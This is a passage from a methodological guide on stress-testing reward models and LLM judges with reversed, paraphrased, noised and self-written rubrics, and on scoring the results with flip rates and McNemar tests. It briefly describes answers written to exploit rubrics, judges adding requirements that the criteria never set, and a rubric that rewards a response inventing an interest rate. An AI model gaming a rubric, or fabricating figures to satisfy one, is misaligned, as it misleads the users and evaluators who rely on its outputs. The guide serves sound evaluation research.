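2. **Write the exact negation.** Here it is "does not give steps". Criteria with two parts need more care. The negation of "names the drug and gives the dose" is "leaves out the drug or the dose". A tester who writes "names no drug and gives no dose" has made a mere opposite, because a response that names the drug without a dose fails both versions. For a criterion of degree, such as "is the shorter response", the tester can reverse the direction and ask for the longer one.

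3. **Write a second reversal without a negation.** "Gives its advice as continuous prose" would work for the basil pair. This version may be only an opposite, so people need to confirm that the two sentences meet it better than the guide does. If a model flips under this version but not under "does not give steps", the model probably has trouble with negation and is not ignoring the criterion.

4. **Paraphrase the original.** "Sets out the procedure in stages" changes most of the words but keeps the meaning. The paraphrase should differ from the original about as much as the reversal does, or a larger effect from the reversal could simply reflect a larger edit. For longer rules, the six properties that Weng and colleagues' annotators compared make a useful checklist: how strong the obligation is, what it covers, its exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, what happens by default, and how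 serious a breach must be.

5. **Have people label every version without seeing the model's verdicts.** They should record a win for one response or a tie under each version, and separately note any pair in which both responses fail. If the criterion belongs to a list, they should also work out whether the change reverses the winner under the whole list. Only those pairs belong in a flip rate. For the others, the tester can still check that the model's preference moves in the right direction.

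6. **Run the original criterion more than once, and run every version in both response orders.** The repeat runs show how many verdicts change when nothing has changed. If 7% of verdicts change between identical runs and 8% change after a paraphrase, the wording accounts for only about one point. If 60% change after the reversal, nearly all of that comes from the new meaning.

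## Testing with the poor criteria that models write themselves

In the tests so far, someone took a criterion that fitted the responses and edited it. When a language model writes the criteria, it makes mistakes that no tester planned. For example, for a request to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays without extra data structures, Qwen3-8B wrote a rubric with incompatible questions about whether the program used a list to store its results and whether it avoided such lists.

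Kawabata and Sugawara collected rubrics like this one and measured how they affected verdicts before building C2, a reward model that can reject a rubric. The problem persists in newer models. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics from eleven recent models on questions that the evidence could not settle. An unsupported answer written to exploit the rubric scored at least as well as an honest one in 8% to 26% of cases.

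### How much a self-written rubric changes the verdict

Kawabata and Sugawara used the hard subset of RM-Bench, in which the worse response is the more polished one. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models, Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B, as verifiers that reason in writing and then pick a response. The untrained version of each model wrote the rubrics from the prompt and both responses, starting with a short analysis and then listing yes-or-no questions.

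In the first experiment, each pair had one rubric, and the researchers measured how it changed the verifier's probability for the correct response:

Δ = p(correct response, with rubric) − p(correct response, without rubric).

Most values of Δ were close to zero for both models. Tulu3's larger shifts were much more often harmful than helpful, while Qwen3's were more balanced.

A small Δ doesn't show that the verifier did not use the rubric. The rubric may contain only questions that both responses pass. The verifier's probability may also already be near 0 or 1, so that even a large shift in the odds hardly changes it. An average Δ near zero is even weaker evidence, because the effects of helpful and harmful rubrics cancel out.

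In the second experiment, the researchers sampled five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 score each rubric from 1 to 5. They counted scores of 4 and 5 as high quality and 1 and 2 as low quality, and kept 300 pairs that had at least one rubric of each kind.

| Verifier | No rubric | Random rubric | High-quality | Low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

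Random rubrics made a net difference of only four to six verdicts out of 300. Yet Qwen3 was clearly using the rubrics, because its accuracy was 25 points higher with good ones than with bad ones. The midpoint between those two accuracies is 62.0%, almost exactly its accuracy with random rubrics.

These figures also give a break-even point. If every rubric is either good or bad, using rubrics beats using none when the share of good ones is above

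(accuracy with none − accuracy with bad) / (accuracy with good − accuracy with bad).

The share is 46% for Qwen3 and 57% for Tulu3. These figures apply only to these 300 pairs, which exclude any pair for which a model didn't write both a good rubric and a bad one.

Rubrics may also be more useful on pairs where the judge is unsure. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had judges compare each pair ten times and supplied a checklist only when the verdicts were inconsistent. This helped several judges, but the differences were statistically significant in only 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method.

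### Varying the share of good rubrics

A system in use will receive both good and bad rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara simulated this by giving each of the 300 pairs either its good rubric or its bad one, in ratios from 9:1 to 1:9. They compared the ordinary verifier with C2, which judges without a rubric when it rejects the one it is given.

For comparison, the table adds calculated results for an ideal filter that follows every good rubric, discards every bad one, and otherwise judges like the ordinary verifier.

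| Model | 90% good rubrics | 10% good rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary verifier | 73% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, C2 | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, ideal filter (calculated) | 73% | 62% |
| Tulu3-8B, ordinary verifier | 53% | 39% |
| Tulu3-8B, C2 | 51% | 46% |
| Tulu3-8B, ideal filter (calculated) | 58% | 51% |

The ordinary verifier's results add little to the second experiment. A weighted average of Qwen3's scores with good and bad rubrics predicts 72% when the good rubrics get a weight of 0.9 and the bad ones 0.1, and 52% when the weights are reversed.

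With Qwen3, C2 lost only 6 points as the rubrics got worse, while the ordinary verifier lost 21. But C2 scored 70% with mostly bad rubrics, higher than the ideal filter's 62%, so rejecting bad rubrics can't be the whole explanation. C2's training probably also made it better at judging without a rubric. Testing C2 on the same pairs with no rubric would show how much of the gain came from this.

With Tulu3, C2 stayed below the ideal filter at both ends of the range and was slightly worse than the ordinary verifier when 90% of the rubrics were good. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that weaker models may reject useful rubrics. A mixture test should include a condition with mostly good rubrics, since a model that rejected every rubric would look perfectly stable.

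### The circularity in the quality grades

All these results depend on GPT-5's grades, so the finding that high-scoring rubrics improved accuracy is partly circular. GPT-5 saw both responses but not the benchmark's label. It was told to reserve the lowest score for rubrics that would lead to incorrect judgments and the highest for those that would reliably lead to the correct one, so it had to decide which response was better. Whenever it agreed with the benchmark, a rubric could earn a high score by favouring the labelled winner.

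The grades measure more than whether a rubric favors the better response. For a problem about the roots of a cubic equation, Tulu3's rubric included an analysis that correctly identified Assistant A's answer as more accurate. GPT-5 still gave the rubric 2 out of 5, probably because its questions were generic.

A second problem in this example is that a verifier could get the pair right by copying the analysis. Copying might also partly explain why rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B raised the average accuracy of Tulu3's verifier on four benchmarks from 55.0% to 70.4%, while Tulu3's own rubrics lowered it to 52.8%. Qwen3-32B may have written better criteria, but it had also seen both responses and could have included its verdict in the rubrics.

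Some grades are also hard to defend. In one puzzle, someone places a plate on top of an apple and then carries the plate from the kitchen to the dining room. Two rubrics state that the apple stays in the kitchen, but GPT-5 gave one a 4 and the other a 1. The rubric that got a 1 also incorrectly states that the apple is under the plate, but that mistake would hardly lead anyone to choose the wrong room.

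The circularity doesn't undermine the finding that verifiers respond to rubrics, because the same pairs were judged with different rubrics. But it makes it unclear whether the verifiers responded to the criteria or to a verdict in the analysis.

### RubricBench and the gap between human and generated rubrics

Zhang and colleagues avoided this leak in RubricBench by having people write rubrics from the prompt alone. Two annotators each drafted a rubric, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts into a list of 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions.

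The benchmark's 1,147 pairs come from existing preference datasets. The researchers kept a pair if the prompt had several requirements, if the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, or if judge models made reasoning errors on it. They then tested seven judges with no rubric, with the judge's own rubric and with the human one:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
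|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Every judge except DeepSeek-v3.2 gained less than 7 points from its own rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own.

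The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that mislead judges. Models can also supply good criteria. Sun and colleagues built a bank of criteria by having a model explain what separated the winner from the loser in thousands of other preference pairs. In their tests, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% with criteria from this bank and 83.1% with human rubrics.

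People also do badly with generated rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, human evaluators were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. This suggests that the rubrics are more at fault than the judges. But the same people weren't tested without a rubric, so it isn't clear whether the generated rubrics misled them or just failed to help.

A generated rubric can reverse a verdict. In one prompt, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice that the rate is missing and ask for it. The generated rubric rewards a correct calculation from assumed figures, so it favours a response that invents a rate of 3%.

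To measure how common such differences are, Zhang and colleagues compared generated criteria with human ones for five rubric-writing methods. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. They call the second figure a hallucination rate, which is too harsh because two criteria matched only if they accepted and rejected essentially the same responses, so a sensible but broader criterion counted as a hallucination. Furuhashi and colleagues found that even checklist items that did not improve agreement with people often overlapped with human-written ones.

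Generating more criteria did not help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with eight. Even with two, it scored higher than with its entire self-written rubric.

### Collecting and grading natural rubrics

A tester can combine the better parts of these designs. The rubrics should come from several models, because the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that generated rubrics are consistent within one model but differ considerably between models. The models should see only the prompt when they write the rubrics, and the tester should delete any analysis they include and keep the criteria.

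Rubrics that models write themselves can be very poor. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs. GPT-4o scored 55.6% with no rubric, 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone, and 66.8% when the rubric writer also saw sample responses. The 42.9% score may be partly due to ties, in which both responses get the same total on the rubric's yes-or-no criteria. Testers should count ties separately from wrong verdicts.

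Grading should then happen in two steps. The first is to judge whether each criterion matters for the task, without looking at the responses. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, do this with a ratio from educational testing. If n out of N experts call a criterion essential, its ratio is

(n − N/2) / (N/2).

If four of five experts called "gives steps" essential for the basil question, its ratio would be 0.6, and if none called "cites case law" essential, its ratio would be −1. Aich and colleagues used experts simulated by GPT-5.5. The average ratio fell when they deliberately made criteria in expert-written rubrics irrelevant, too rigid or easy to exploit.

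Asking a model what is wrong with a rubric is less reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified the planted defect, or its absence, in 56.7% of cases. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so a tester who relied on it would label most good rubrics as bad.

Like a rubric's weights, the ratio measures a criterion's importance, not whether the criterion separates the responses. In the second step, people should therefore read the responses and record which one the whole rubric favours, if either, without seeing which one the benchmark labels as preferred.

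Interpreting a wrong verdict requires this second grade. If the rubric favours the response that people rejected, a verifier that follows it exactly will lose accuracy. Many of the wrong verdicts behind the low scores in Kawabata and Sugawara's experiments may therefore come from verifiers that applied a bad rubric correctly.

### What natural and edited criteria each reveal

Rubrics that models write themselves show which mistakes are common. Kawabata and Sugawara read 80 rubrics by Qwen3-8B without knowing which model wrote them, and recorded every error. The last column gives the closest of the three noising operations that Jia and colleagues used.

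| Error | Share of rubrics | Nearest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Too abstract to apply | 33.8% | none |
| Irrelevant criteria | 26.3% | addition |
| Missing key requirements | 21.3% | removal |
| Demands beyond the prompt | 12.5% | addition |
| Contradictory criteria | 3.8% | replacement |
| No error | 35.0% | none |

The most common error in generated rubrics is relying on abstract questions such as "Is it accurate?", and none of the edits reproduces it. Contradictions were the rarest error, but the edit most like them, replacement, did the most damage in Jia and colleagues' tests. A model's average score on edited lists therefore poorly predicts its accuracy with generated rubrics.

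Edited criteria are better for finding causes. A good and a bad natural rubric for the same pair can differ in length, wording and several kinds of error at once, so nobody can tell which difference produced Qwen3's 25-point gap. An edit changes one known thing, and the tester can work out the new label from the criteria. However, the defects may be unrealistically simple. Aich and colleagues planted one at a time and acknowledge that real rubrics fail in subtler, overlapping ways.

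The two methods work best in sequence. A tester can first count the errors in rubrics written by the model that will write them in practice, and then make edits that reproduce the common errors. For example, if a third of the rubrics are too abstract, the tester would replace "numbers its steps" with "is clear" in the criterion for the basil pair and check whether the reward model still chooses the guide.

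## Running the test and scoring it

Once every version of the criteria has a label, the tester can run the reward model on the same response pairs under each version. If the pairs differed between versions, a drop in accuracy might only mean that one set was harder.

### The runs

For the basil pair, a full test has these runs:

| Run | Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion | none | the default preference |
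| Original | "gives steps" | accuracy when the criterion fits |
| Repeat | "gives steps" | changes that happen by chance |
| Paraphrase | "sets out the procedure in stages" | changes due to wording |
| Reversal | "does not give steps" | whether the verdict changes when it should |
| Noised list | "gives steps" and "cites case law" | whether the verdict stays when it should |

Each run should show the responses in both orders, because testing only one can miss many errors. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Mistral-Small-24B named an unsupported winner in 119 conflicts in the original order and in 129 others after the swap. The total was 248 of 1,345 conflicts, or 18.4%, about twice the rate in either order alone.

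The repeat need not cover every pair, but a small one gives only a rough estimate of how often verdicts change. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) repeated 10% of its items, which would be 98 pairs in a test of 980. If 7% of the verdicts on those 98 pairs changed, the 95% confidence interval would be about 5 percentage points either way, too wide to compare with a small paraphrase effect. Repeating all 980 would narrow it to 1.6 points either way.

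Repeated runs show whether a judge's scores are stable, but not whether they are correct. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays several times each. Most judges were already consistent with one or two runs. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, even the most accurate judge's errors were larger than the differences between two trained human raters.

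Everything except the criterion should stay fixed, including the model version. When Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the average mark fell by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Another model was withdrawn by its provider halfway through the study. The instructions around the criterion also affect the results. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, told judges to pass a response only if it met the criterion explicitly and completely. On records of AI agents writing code, this instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

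### One criterion at a time or the whole list

The main argument for judging criteria one at a time is the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects their ratings of others.

Early language-model judges had a severe version of this problem. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, made 18 kinds of edit to short texts such as summaries, each meant to damage one quality without affecting unrelated ones. When an edit made the text contradict its source, GPT-3.5's non-contradiction rating fell by 3.68 points, as it should, but its fluency rating also fell by 2.80. The spillover remained when the researchers left the criterion empty, so it probably came from the model's default way of judging. Telling the judge to rely only on the stated criterion helped slightly and unreliably. GPT-4 detected more of the damage than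 GPT-3.5, but its unrelated ratings also changed more.

More recent judges seem better at telling qualities apart. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports that two judges separated coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency about as sharply as experts did, and far more sharply than crowd workers. But the judges grouped these qualities differently from the experts, whose coherence ratings tended to agree with their relevance ratings, and whose consistency ratings tended to agree with their fluency ratings. A judge can therefore treat two criteria as distinct but distinguish them differently from people.

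Separate calls reduce the halo effect. In Sunkavalli's study, six low-cost judges rated five writing skills in a single call, then in five separate calls. The typical correlation between ratings, after accounting for real differences between the essays, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. In a matched comparison, the more halo-prone of two trained human raters showed at least as much of the effect as any judge.

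How checking several criteria in one call affects accuracy depends on the material. Peng and colleagues found small and mixed changes when judges did this for research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For coding records averaging 49,400 tokens, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Rao and Callison-Burch had their judges check criteria both together and separately on nine sets of human-labelled data, and their main conclusions stayed the same.

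A test should use the same method as the finished system. The models Jia and colleagues trained read the whole list of criteria, so testing them on single criteria would miss how they combine them. Single-criterion runs are still useful for finding the cause of an error. If a judge is right about "gives steps", "explains its reasons" and "is concise" separately but picks the wrong winner from the full list, the error comes from how it combines them. If it is wrong about one of the three, it may have combined the criteria correctly and picked the wrong winner because of that mistake.

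### The measures

In these formulas, N is the number of pairs, and c and c′ are two versions of the criteria.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under c | correct verdicts under c / N |
| Paired flip rate | pairs with different verdicts under c and c′ / N |
| Desired-flip rate | pairs judged correctly under both c and c′ / pairs whose label reverses |
| Log-odds shift | average of L(c′) − L(c), where L = ln(p / (1 − p)) |
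| Tie rate | ties declared under c / N |

The tester should report the paired flip rate next to the flip rate between identical runs. The tester should also compare only runs that show the responses in the same order, because otherwise position effects will count as flips.

The desired-flip rate counts only pairs that the model gets right both times. A model that picks the two sentences under "gives steps" and the guide under "does not give steps" has also flipped, but both choices are wrong, so the pair does not count.

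For the log-odds shift, p is the probability the model gives to the response favoured by the new criterion. In a pointwise Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds L is the difference between the two scores. In the invented scores for the basil pair, the guide scored 1.5 higher than the two-sentence response without a criterion and 2.5 lower under "is concise", a shift of 4.0 towards the two-sentence response. For a prompted judge, p can be calculated from the probabilities of the possible verdicts. If the judge reasons in writing first, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, and repeating the run and counting verdicts gives a better estimate.

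Averaging L over both orders removes a constant position bias. Suppose a judge gives the favoured response a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average is 1.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79. Half their difference, 0.90, is the log-odds advantage of coming first.

When several judges take the test, a statistical model can separate their effects. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use

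ln(p / (1 − p)) = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + error,

where p is the probability that judge j prefers response A in pair i under condition c. The term q_i is the judges' shared preference for A, a_j is how strongly judge j follows it, and b_j is that judge's general leaning towards A. The condition shifts all judges by δ_c and judge j by a further κ_jc. A large δ_c after a paraphrase suggests that the new wording changed the meaning, while a large κ_jc points to one unreliable judge. For reversals, the tester should first relabel the responses so that A is always the one the new criterion favours. Otherwise, correct shifts towards A in some pairs and towards B in others would cancel out.

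The tie rate should be split by label, because a tie is correct for some pairs and wrong for others. A prompted judge should have separate answers for "equal" and "the criteria don't settle it", as in the main experiment by Pan and colleagues. A model that outputs only scores needs a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie. *Omni-Reward* uses the threshold that gives the model the highest accuracy on the test items, which inflates its measured accuracy. Choosing the threshold on separate pairs would be fairer.

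### What a drop in accuracy leaves out

Many robustness tests measure only how far accuracy falls after a change, so a model that ignores the criterion would get the best possible score.

In Jia and colleagues' data, for example, Qwen3-4B without any criteria picked the response that users had preferred in 59.5% of the items on held-out topics. It therefore scored 59.5% on D+, where the criteria support that response, and 40.5% on D−, where they support the other one. A criterion-blind model with the same verdicts would keep both scores after any removal, addition or replacement. Its drop of zero would be smaller than that of any model with more than a billion parameters in the noising tests.

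Because D+ and D− have opposite labels, a model that ignores the criteria always gets scores on the two that add up to 100%. GPT-4.1's scores add up to 185.0%, so it uses the criteria.

Even for a model that does use them, the drop says little about how many verdicts changed. GPT-4.1's accuracy on D− fell from 89.3% to 72.1% after replacement. Let x be the share of items that went from right to wrong, and y the share that went from wrong to right. Then

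x − y = 89.3% − 72.1% = 17.2%,

and the flip rate is x + y. The flip rate is lowest when no item improved, so that y = 0 and x = 17.2%. It is highest when every item that began wrong became right. Those items were 10.7% of the total, which gives y = 10.7%, x = 27.9% and a flip rate of 38.6%. The published accuracies fit any flip rate between 17.2% and 38.6%.

Given two accuracies p₁ and p₂, the flip rate can be anywhere from |p₁ − p₂| to the smaller of p₁ + p₂ and 2 − p₁ − p₂. This range is widest when accuracy is near 50%. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the prompts and responses in an existing benchmark for *reWordBench*. On its difficult chat questions, a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy fell 6.6 points, from 70.6%. If the paraphrases covered all the same pairs, between 6.6% and about 65% of the verdicts could have changed. Wu and colleagues define robustness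 as keeping the same ranking, so the flip rate would have measured it directly.

### Whether a change is larger than chance

A paired test uses only the items whose correctness changed. Let n₁ be the number that went from right to wrong and n₂ the number that went from wrong to right. If the new criteria made no difference to accuracy, a changed item would be equally likely to go either way, and

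z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. This is McNemar's test. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is

d ± 1.96 × √((f − d²) / N),

where d = (n₁ − n₂) / N is the drop and f = (n₁ + n₂) / N is the flip rate.

GPT-4.1's accuracies on the 980 items correspond to 875 correct verdicts before replacement and 707 after, a drop of 168 items, or 17.1% of the total (17.2 using the rounded published percentages). The table shows the calculation for both extremes.

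| | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then wrong | 168 | 273 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 105 |
| Flip rate | 17.1% | 38.6% |
| z | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| 95% interval for the drop | 14.8 to 19.5 points | 13.4 to 20.9 points |

In both cases, the drop is far larger than chance would explain. When a difference is small, its significance can depend on how many verdicts changed. GPT-4.1 got 818 items right after removal and 806 after addition, a difference of 12. If only 12 verdicts had changed, z would be 3.5. If 38 or more had changed, z would be below 1.96. Since the model made over 160 mistakes on each set, at least 38 changes seem likely, but only the item-by-item verdicts can confirm this.

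For models that output probabilities, a test can also detect a loss of confidence that doesn't change the verdict. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) subtract the probability of the correct response after a change from its probability before. They calculate the t-statistic, which is the average difference divided by its standard error. They then randomly reverse the signs of the individual differences B times and count how often the new t-statistic is at least as large as the original. If this happens k times, the p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1). For example, if B is 9,999 and k is 0, the p-value is 0.0001.

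A loss can be statistically significant without being important, so Zang and colleagues also divide the average difference by its standard deviation to get an effect size. They reject a model only if both the p-value and the effect size cross a threshold. With 980 pairs, an effect size of 0.1, which most researchers would call small, gives a t-statistic of 3.1 and easily passes the significance test. The test also measures only the average difference, so large gains on some pairs can offset large losses on others, and the flip rate is still needed to detect those losses.

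Two versions of the same pair, or two orders of it, are not independent evidence, so a tester who runs 980 pairs in both orders has 980 units, not 1,960. Rao and Callison-Burch resample whole units with replacement 10,000 times and recalculate the difference each time. The middle 95% of those differences is the interval.

Running many conditions also produces false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Rao and Callison-Burch use Holm's correction, which limits the chance of any false alarm, while Zang and colleagues limit the expected share of false alarms among the problems they report.

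A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that a model is stable. Rao and Callison-Burch call two judges equal only if the 90% interval for their difference lies within 5 points of zero. When they compared three language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, 11 of the 27 comparisons showed neither a difference nor equality. A claim that paraphrasing has no effect should pass the same kind of test.

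### Measuring the pull of the default preference

The simplest measure is the gap between D+ and D−. These are the scores on held-out topics, with a last column calculated from them:

| Model | D+ | D− | Gap | Pairs right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 6.4 | 85.0–89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | 11.8 | 78.4–83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 78.6% | 7.6 | 64.8–78.6% |
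| CRM-4B | 97.0% | 97.5% | −0.5 | 94.5–97.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, no criteria | 59.5% | 40.5% | 19.0 | 0% |

The last column is the desired-flip rate between the two lists. It is at most the lower of the two accuracies and at least their sum minus 100%. For the model without criteria it is exactly zero.

CRM-4B, the reward model that Jia and colleagues trained on such lists, shows almost no gap. The prompted judges do, and the gap probably understates how strongly their default preferences affect them, because it sorts items by the user's choice and not by the model's own. Suppose a model's default agrees with the user in a share a of pairs. Let h be its accuracy when the criteria support its default and l its accuracy when they oppose it. Then

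D+ accuracy = a·h + (1 − a)·l

D− accuracy = (1 − a)·h + a·l

and subtracting the second from the first gives

gap = (2a − 1)(h − l).

For Qwen3-4B, a is 0.595, so 2a − 1 is 0.19, and a gap of 7.6 points would require h − l to be 40 points. That is slightly more than is possible, because h + l must equal 164.8% and h can't exceed 100%, which limits h − l to 35.2 points. Part of the gap must therefore have another cause, such as chance or better-fitting criteria in D+. But a gap of under 8 points is still compatible with a default preference that lowers the model's score by about 35 points whenever the criteria oppose it.

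*Omni-Reward* first runs each model without criteria and sorts the items by whether the model's verdict matches the label. Items that match form the "invariant" group, and the rest form the "shifted" group. The paper then supplies the criteria and compares accuracy on the two groups. Accuracy was 26.3% lower on the shifted group for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both are older models, but the method works for any model.

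Some of that difference may come from the items. A model is more likely to misjudge a pair whose differences are hard to see, both with and without the criterion, so the shifted group would contain more of the hard items. Using each pair twice with opposite labels, as in D+ and D−, solves this problem because every pair then contributes one item to each group.

Log-odds give a measure for each pair. Let L₊ be the log-odds of response A under a criterion that favours A, and L₋ its log-odds under one that favours B. If the two criteria push equally hard in opposite directions, then

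push of the criterion = (L₊ − L₋) / 2

remaining default preference = (L₊ + L₋) / 2.

In the invented scores for the basil pair, the guide's log-odds are 3.0 under "gives steps" and −2.5 under "is concise". The criterion's push is 2.75, and the remaining default preference is 0.25, about a sixth of the guide's 1.5 lead without a criterion. An exact negation, such as "does not give steps", fits the assumption of equal pushes better than "is concise" does, if the model can handle "not".

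### When a judge applies a different rule

A judge can also replace the stated criterion with a more general norm, even if it has no default preference for either response. In TradeoffBench, for example, judges followed the majority rule even after Pan and colleagues had banned it.

Peng and colleagues give another example, condensed from a real case. A coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions, so it should have failed. The judge passed it for keeping the key secret, which is a sensible norm but was not the criterion.

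Judges also add their own requirements. Peng and colleagues read the errors of leading models and found that the models had required specific wording or reasoning that the criterion did not mention. On coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions, or conditions that had never arisen, as requirements. It was still the most accurate of the 18 judges on those records, at 89.4%, so high accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of error.

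Sometimes the human labels contain the extra norm. In six of the seven sets of graded ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch used, Jev and all three language-model judges gave lower average ratings than people did. The people had used each dataset's original instructions, while the judges read criteria the researchers had written. The people may have followed conventions that those criteria left out.

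Agreement between judges doesn't show whether they or the human labels are right. On Jev's most confident errors, the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The judges may all share a bias, or the human raters may have used a convention that only they knew. The tester has to read a sample of these cases and check whether the written criterion supports the label.

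### Matching patterns to causes

| Pattern of scores | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| D+ and D− add up to about 100%, and no change to the criteria flips verdicts | The model is criterion-blind | Compare its verdicts with the no-criterion run |
| D+ is well above D−, or the invariant group well above the shifted one | The default preference competes with the criterion | Calculate the remaining default preference for each pair |
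| Swapping the responses changes many verdicts | Position bias | Average the log-odds over both orders |
| Accuracy barely moves, but many more verdicts flip than between identical runs | Gains and losses cancel out | Count the changes in each direction |
| A paraphrase flips nearly as many verdicts as a reversal | The model reacts to wording more than meaning | Try a second paraphrase and have people confirm its meaning |
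| Verdicts flip under a positively worded reversal but not under "not" | The model misreads negation | Test affirmative and negated forms with the same meaning |
| Single criteria are right, but the verdict on the list is wrong | The model combines the criteria badly or uses other weights | State the weights in the prompt |
| The model names winners when every criterion is irrelevant | It has no way to declare a tie, or it falls back on general quality | Add a tie option, then compare with the no-criterion run |
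| Several judges agree with each other but not with the labels | The judges share a bias, or the labels follow an unwritten convention | Have people relabel a sample from the written criterion alone |

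## Training a reward model to cope with ill-fitting criteria

Developers can fix some of these faults with a better prompt, such as one that states the weights or allows a tie. They have to train the model if a default preference keeps overriding the criterion or the model combines a list of criteria badly. The training method that needs the fewest resources adds criteria to existing response pairs. The one that needs the most also trains a second model to write rubrics, and more than doubles the resources needed for each verdict.

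### Pairs labelled by criterion

Jia and colleagues trained CRM-4B on a single GPU in at most three passes through the data. They then changed one component at a time to see which mattered. The table shows accuracy on the topic split, with the average for the criterion split in the last column.

| Version of the 4B model | D+ | D− | Removal | Addition | Replacement | Average | Average, criterion split |
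|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 86.2% | 78.6% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 67.9% | 75.7% | 69.7% |
| Pairwise, trained without noise | 97.5% | 96.2% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 89.5% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Pairwise, trained with noise (CRM-4B) | 97.0% | 97.5% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 93.5% | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Pointwise | 78.4% | 76.0% | 67.2% | 68.3% | 65.6% | 71.1% | 70.9% |

Most of the gain came from the criterion labels. Training without noise raised the topic average by 18.2 points, and noise added another 1.7. On the criterion split, training without noise added 24.1 points and noise added another 0.8.

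Extra training alone does not explain this. When Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the model without criteria, its agreement with users' choices rose from 59.5% to 64.6% on the topic split and fell from 65.1% to 62.3% on the criterion split.

*Omni-Reward* reports a similar result for a different model. Its training set has 317,000 pairs, of which 69,000 come with a criterion. Leaving out those pairs lowered overall accuracy from 65.4% to 58.7%, and accuracy on text responses from 75.3% to 54.9%. The untrained base model scored 61.4% on text, so training on general preferences alone made it worse at following criteria.

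Noise helped most with replacement, raising accuracy on the topic split by 4.0 points, or about 39 of the 980 items. At most 167 items can have changed between right and wrong, so McNemar's z is at least 3.0, and chance variation among the items is unlikely to explain the gain. Noise did not help with removal on the criterion split, where accuracy was 94.0% without it and 93.3% with it. That difference is only about five of 793 items, so it isn't good evidence that noise hurt accuracy.

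CRM-4B was trained on the same three kinds of noise it was tested on, so it may have learned to pick the side with more criteria. That rule is correct for these labels but wrong for a user who cares mostly about one criterion. When trained without noise, the model scored 89.5% on replacement, which is therefore a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar noise. A developer could also train on removal and addition only, then test on replacement.

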